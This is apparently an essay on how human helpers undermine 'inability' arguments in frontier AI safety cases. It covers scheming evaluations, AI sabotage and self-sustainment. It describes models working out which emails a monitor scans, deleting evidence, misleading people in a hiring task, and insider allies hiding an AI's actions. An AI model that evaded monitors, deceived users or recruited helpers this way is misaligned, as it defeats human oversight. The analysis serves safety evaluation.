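It can also be hard to tell whether an AI is missing one step or many. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest hacking challenges in an older set, which tests single bottlenecks such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. It solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer set, which simulates whole attacks. Google DeepMind took this as confirmation that the model was below its danger threshold for cyberattacks. But that threshold concerns how much the model would help a human attacker, and the model attempted the challenges without one. The scores don't show whether the model got stuck once per attack, in which case a moderately skilled attacker might have got it moving again, or made errors throughout, in which case the attacker would have had to do much more.

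### Too many mistakes

Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report lists weak reliability on highly complex tasks as the first of three key claims about Claude Opus 4. This kind of argument assumes that the plan is long, that the AI often makes mistakes, and that neither the AI nor anyone else will fix enough of them. To support it, a developer needs success rates for the individual steps of long tasks and a measure of how often the AI notices its own errors.

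Hired workers barely weaken this argument, because each of them improves only a step or two. In plan B, the twenty-step computer project, two helpers barely changed the AI's chance of success, while an ally who improved every step raised it to 36%. An ally with less time would have an effect somewhere in between. If he raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.95 at each step he works on, he has to work on nine of the twenty steps to give the plan even a 1% chance. The developer should therefore measure how many hours of repair the AI needs to complete a comparable plan. If the AI succeeds even once within the hours that a real ally might give, the argument fails.

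Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro didn't consistently succeed at complex sabotage of AI research. Google DeepMind agreed that the model couldn't yet do this reliably from start to finish "without intervention". That may be right, but it covers only the model working alone, and a disloyal researcher could intervene several times a day.

### The AI adds nothing

Some inability arguments hold no matter who helps the AI. If people do no better with an AI than without it, the number and skill of its helpers don't matter. GPT-2 is harmless for this reason, whoever uses it.

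A developer who makes this argument has to compare people who use the AI with equally skilled people who use older tools, at several skill levels, and find no difference. The argument fails if any group does better with the AI. It also fails if the AI persuades even one person to try something she would never have tried, because the AI then supplied her motive. The argument therefore holds only for weak models, or for harms that people can already cause and would attempt anyway. In the second case it is correct but not very reassuring, since the harm may still happen.

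*Safety case template for frontier AI*, written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British institute, uses a weaker version of this argument. In its worked example, an attacker with some technical knowledge but no security expertise wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI can't raise this attacker to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". That claim can still hold if the AI helps the attacker by less than a whole tier.

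To support the claim, the developer sets hacking puzzles that test whether someone can find and exploit flaws. Ideally, people at each tier also attempt the puzzles without AI, so that the AI's score can be compared with theirs. The template lists several weaknesses in its own argument, including that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose puzzles the AI does badly on, and that a government might have better training data than the evaluators used.

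The template already assumes a human attacker, so a committed ally with the same skills adds little that it doesn't cover. It therefore holds up better than a claim about an AI working alone, but it has two gaps. The first is that it lets developers limit testing to the easiest routes to harm. That may not be enough when helpers are skilled, because an expert can sometimes use advice that a novice can't. Google DeepMind reports that in outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro on chemical and biological weapons, the model could save time for technically trained users but gave others little help and sometimes made them worse off.

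The second gap is in the testing. The template allows for experiments in which people work with the AI, but gives details only for an automated test, in which the AI attempts the puzzles while an evaluator oversees it. It leaves to future research whether AI could make attacks larger or more frequent without making attackers more skilled, and what to do about AI systems that act autonomously. The template called autonomous attacks speculative in 2024. By December 2026, two OpenAI models were breaking into a defended network with their safeguards off and no human help. A novice who only had to type the request would presumably have gained far more than a tier, so the template's claim would now fail for those models.

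### More help than the budget allows

A developer can also concede that the AI could cause harm with enough help, but argue that it would need more than a stated number of people, hours or dollars. To measure how much help the AI needs, the developer can give it more and more until it succeeds. Showing that the AI couldn't get that much help requires evidence from outside the laboratory. The argument fails if the AI succeeds within the stated limit or obtains more help than the limit allows.

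A Google DeepMind method could be adapted to estimate how much human help an AI would have to find to carry out a cyberattack. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions. Experts then estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might come to automate. The aim was to learn how much cheaper AI would make attacks for people, but the same estimates could also show how much of the work would still need humans.

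Suppose an attack takes $2 million of skilled work and an AI can do 90% of it. The AI then needs $200,000 worth of human help, well over a budget of $50,000. If the next version can do 98%, it needs only $40,000 worth, which is within the budget. An improvement that looks small on a test has cut the required help by four-fifths, so an inability argument that relies on a limited budget can fail suddenly.

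A budget limits the help an AI can get from paid workers more reliably than the help it can get from allies. Workers expect to be paid, so an AI with $50,000 can buy only a limited number of hours unless it earns more. An ally may work for free, contribute savings or own a company. A developer can still assume a limit on an ally's hours and wealth, but that limit is a guess about who might volunteer. The developer also has to specify a time period, since help that exceeds the budget for one month may fit easily within the budget for two years.

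### Too fast or too large for people

An inability argument can still hold if a plan requires something the AI does badly, and requires it so often or so quickly that skilled helpers would be too few or too slow. In the TaskRabbit test, a puzzle expired before GPT-4 could use the worker's answer. To make this argument, a developer has to show how often the human step comes up, how fast helpers can do it, and that nobody can do it in advance.

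Suppose a plan needs 100,000 online accounts, and a person has to spend two minutes on each. That is about 3,300 hours of work. To finish in a day, the AI needs just over 400 people working eight-hour shifts, which would cost about $50,000 at $15 an hour. An AI with that much money could hire enough workers, so the developer's inability argument again depends on the AI's budget. If all the accounts have to be ready within ten minutes, the AI needs 20,000 people at once, and the inability argument is much stronger.

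The argument fails if people can do the slow work beforehand, or if one human action can start a fast process. Barrett and colleagues describe two accidents that happened the second way. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Neither accident required many people or quick work, because the software ran automatically. An ally who could approve one such change might be more useful to an AI than thousands of freelancers. A pathogen also spreads without further human help after someone releases it.

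This form of the argument therefore holds best for long contests, such as keeping thousands of copies of an AI running while defenders try to remove them, because the step that needs a human keeps recurring and nobody can prepare for every occurrence. The argument fails once the AI learns to do that step itself.

### The scheming inability case

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, argues that an AI needs two abilities to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. It needs basic situational awareness, which means understanding its own circumstances well enough to use them, and stealth at the level of the top 5% of people. The paper's safety case, presented at IASEAI 2026, a conference on safe and ethical AI, depends on these abilities being absent. Outside reviewers criticised the case for not defining its system.

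They tested seven models: three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 (Flash, Pro and Deep Think), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's R1. To pass one of the five stealth tests, a model had to do better than the top half of a group of people, in some tests as few as five. To pass one of the eleven awareness tests, it had to succeed more than 20% of the time. The case would fail only if a model passed at least four stealth tests and at least nine awareness tests. No model passed more than two stealth tests or three awareness tests. (Deep Think passed a stealth test that the others failed, but failed three others.)

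Even an unwitting helper might supply the awareness an AI lacks. In a typical test, a setting prevents the AI from finishing its task, and the AI has to notice the setting and change it. Most failures occurred because the AI didn't notice the setting. When Phuong and colleagues told the models about the relevant settings, the models succeeded far more often. An engineer might innocently provide the same information by pasting a manual into a prompt. Barrett and colleagues point out that a deployed AI can also gain awareness from its instructions, its memory and the documents it retrieves.

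Stealth is harder to delegate, but an ally inside the company could supply much of it. In one test, a monitor scans only some outgoing emails, and the AI has to work out which. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed this 35% of the time, but someone who knew the rule could tell it. In another test, the AI has to make a user miss a meeting and then remove the evidence. Some models worked out that they should delete the key email, but none of those whose steps the researchers tracked cleaned up the log. A colleague with access could do that for them. The stealth requirement comes from the observation that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. That observation is much less reassuring if the employee who reviews the AI's work is helping it.

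One of the tests that models passed already includes an unwitting helper. A person had to choose between two job applicants with help from an assistant that was secretly trying to make them pick the worse one. People with an honest assistant, or none, almost always chose correctly. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the saboteur, they chose wrongly without becoming suspicious in 43% of trials, compared with 32% when human researchers played that role. Phuong and colleagues concluded that people who are short of time are surprisingly easy to influence. So the models did best at stealth when a person carried out the harmful step for them.

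An ally could also retrain the AI. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that a malicious person might train a model to carry out a harmful plan it couldn't have come up with itself, and recommends that safety cases address this separately.

Google's next generation of models didn't surpass these results. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had passed three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company later reported gains in this area for Gemini 3.1 Pro without giving details, and judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold. In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that such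 thresholds are for harm that is "significant but not severe".

The original case covered only the models tested and their immediate successors, so it doesn't apply to current models, however they would score on the same tests. The recent break-ins by OpenAI's models provide little evidence about stealth because no security team was watching. Someone would have to rerun the stealth and awareness tests, preferably with an engineer who is allowed to answer the AI's questions.

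### Are helpers on the checklist?

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a "defeater". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist of 19 kinds of defeater for inability arguments, using the British cyber template as an example. Some concern logic, such as using "uplift" in two senses. Others concern unforeseen events, missing evidence or the developer's biases.

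People appear on the list mainly as possible abusers of the AI. One question asks whether the developer has considered "insiders, organized groups, or low-resource users", but none asks who might help an AI that has its own aim, which is a natural omission in a checklist about misuse. Another question asks whether a developer's separate safety cases make compatible assumptions. Answering it might still reveal the problem, for example if the misuse case leaves out AIs with their own aims and the autonomy case leaves out human helpers. The paper also proposes a category of "contextual doubt" for external conditions the developer can't control, and potential helpers fit it well. A direct question would be better: "Have you stated who might help the AI, what they would know, and how much they could do?"

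Barrett and colleagues also show how much an extra assumption can lower overall confidence. They calculated that a small fragment of the template, with seven independent parts that all have to hold, needs 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. If the developer adds an eighth part, that nobody will help the AI, and is 90% sure of it, overall confidence falls to about 86%.

A language model could supply an estimate for that 90%, but the estimate would be hard to check. The same paper used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, playing experts of different kinds, to estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Repeated runs gave similar answers, mostly between 62% and 73%, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The researchers could check the method against 100 forecasting questions with known answers, but there is no comparable record of people being asked to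 help an AI.

### Rewriting a bare claim

"The model cannot sustain itself" is a typical inability claim, and nobody can test it against helpers because it doesn't mention any. A bounded version might read:

> Over 90 days, this version of the model cannot earn enough to cover its costs in the final month, even with its safeguards removed, the best agent software now available, and the help listed below.

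| | Hired workers | Ally |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to five | One |
| Skill | Ordinary office and technical work | A junior systems administrator |
| Knowledge | Their own task and a cover story | The AI's aim and the whole plan |
| Hours | 60 in total | 10 a week |
| Budget | Paid from $3,000 of starting money | Lends a bank account but no money |

These figures are only examples, and a developer would have to defend each one. The claim concerns income in the final month because the AI could survive for a while on its starting money. At the server prices that Air and colleagues give for a small model, $3,000 would last two to four months even if the AI earned nothing.

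To test the claim, the developer could give the AI a server, the money and a legal business to run. The workers would be contractors who had agreed to take part in a study without knowing its purpose, and an employee would play the ally. The developer would watch the whole trial and be able to stop it. Because the business has to be legal, a failure wouldn't show that the AI couldn't support itself through fraud. The developer would need to test that separately, with simulated victims.

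Even if the AI failed in 30 independent trials, its true chance of success could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 trials without a success. The developer would learn more from increasing the ally's weekly hours until the AI succeeded. If it first succeeded at 40 hours, the claim would have a reasonable margin of safety. If it succeeded at 12, the claim would be true but close to useless, because a real ally might easily work two hours more than the claim assumed.

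The claim also needs an expiry date. The scheming case was meant to last about four months, and its reviewers, Barrett and colleagues, objected that this limit wasn't tied to anything measurable. They want a safety case to specify the model version, setting and abilities it covers, and the events that require a new assessment. For the bounded claim, those events would include retraining, better agent software, cheaper servers, and a documented case of someone giving an AI more help than the table allows. Four months seems a sensible maximum even if none of these happens.

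An expiry date on an inability claim is little use once the model's weights are public. Before publishing them, the developer would need a safety margin wide enough to cover years of better software and more help from people.

### When the argument is no longer about inability

A developer whose inability argument fails once helpers are allowed may switch to a different argument and still call it an inability argument. One way to check is to ask what would have to change for the harm to happen. If the AI would have to become more capable, or get more help than the claim allows, the argument is still about inability. If the AI could already cause the harm with that much help but wouldn't try, the argument is about its dispositions. If the developer's monitoring would stop it, the argument is about safeguards, and if banks, marketplaces or the police would stop it, the argument is about society's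 defences.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* makes a similar division by multiplying three probabilities: that the AI can scheme, that it will if it can, and that this leads to an unacceptable outcome. People's willingness to help the AI would most directly affect the third probability, but the formula has no separate term for it. The paper mentions collaboration between humans and AIs but sets it aside to focus on AIs as the main actors. Yet its list of threats includes an AI that persuades politicians or executives to act for it.

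Published cases often mix these arguments. The cyber template uses the inability argument only for familiar kinds of attack. For new kinds, it relies on the developer to watch for them and take the model offline in time. The template acknowledges that the harm might come too quickly for this, and that developers have strong reasons not to switch off a product. The scheming case relies on ordinary workplace oversight, so it is partly a safeguards argument. Anthropic's pilot report openly argues first from Opus 4's weak abilities, then from its lack of consistent dangerous goals, and finally from monitoring.

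Evidence about how a model tends to behave can't repair an inability argument. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the testers pushed harder. But a model that rarely misbehaves may still be able to do serious harm, and a human helper with access to the weights could train it to misbehave more often.

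Society's defences are the easiest obstacles to mistake for the AI's own limits. If an AI fails a bank's identity check, for example, the developer may record that it can't open an account, even though the bank's rules were part of what stopped it.
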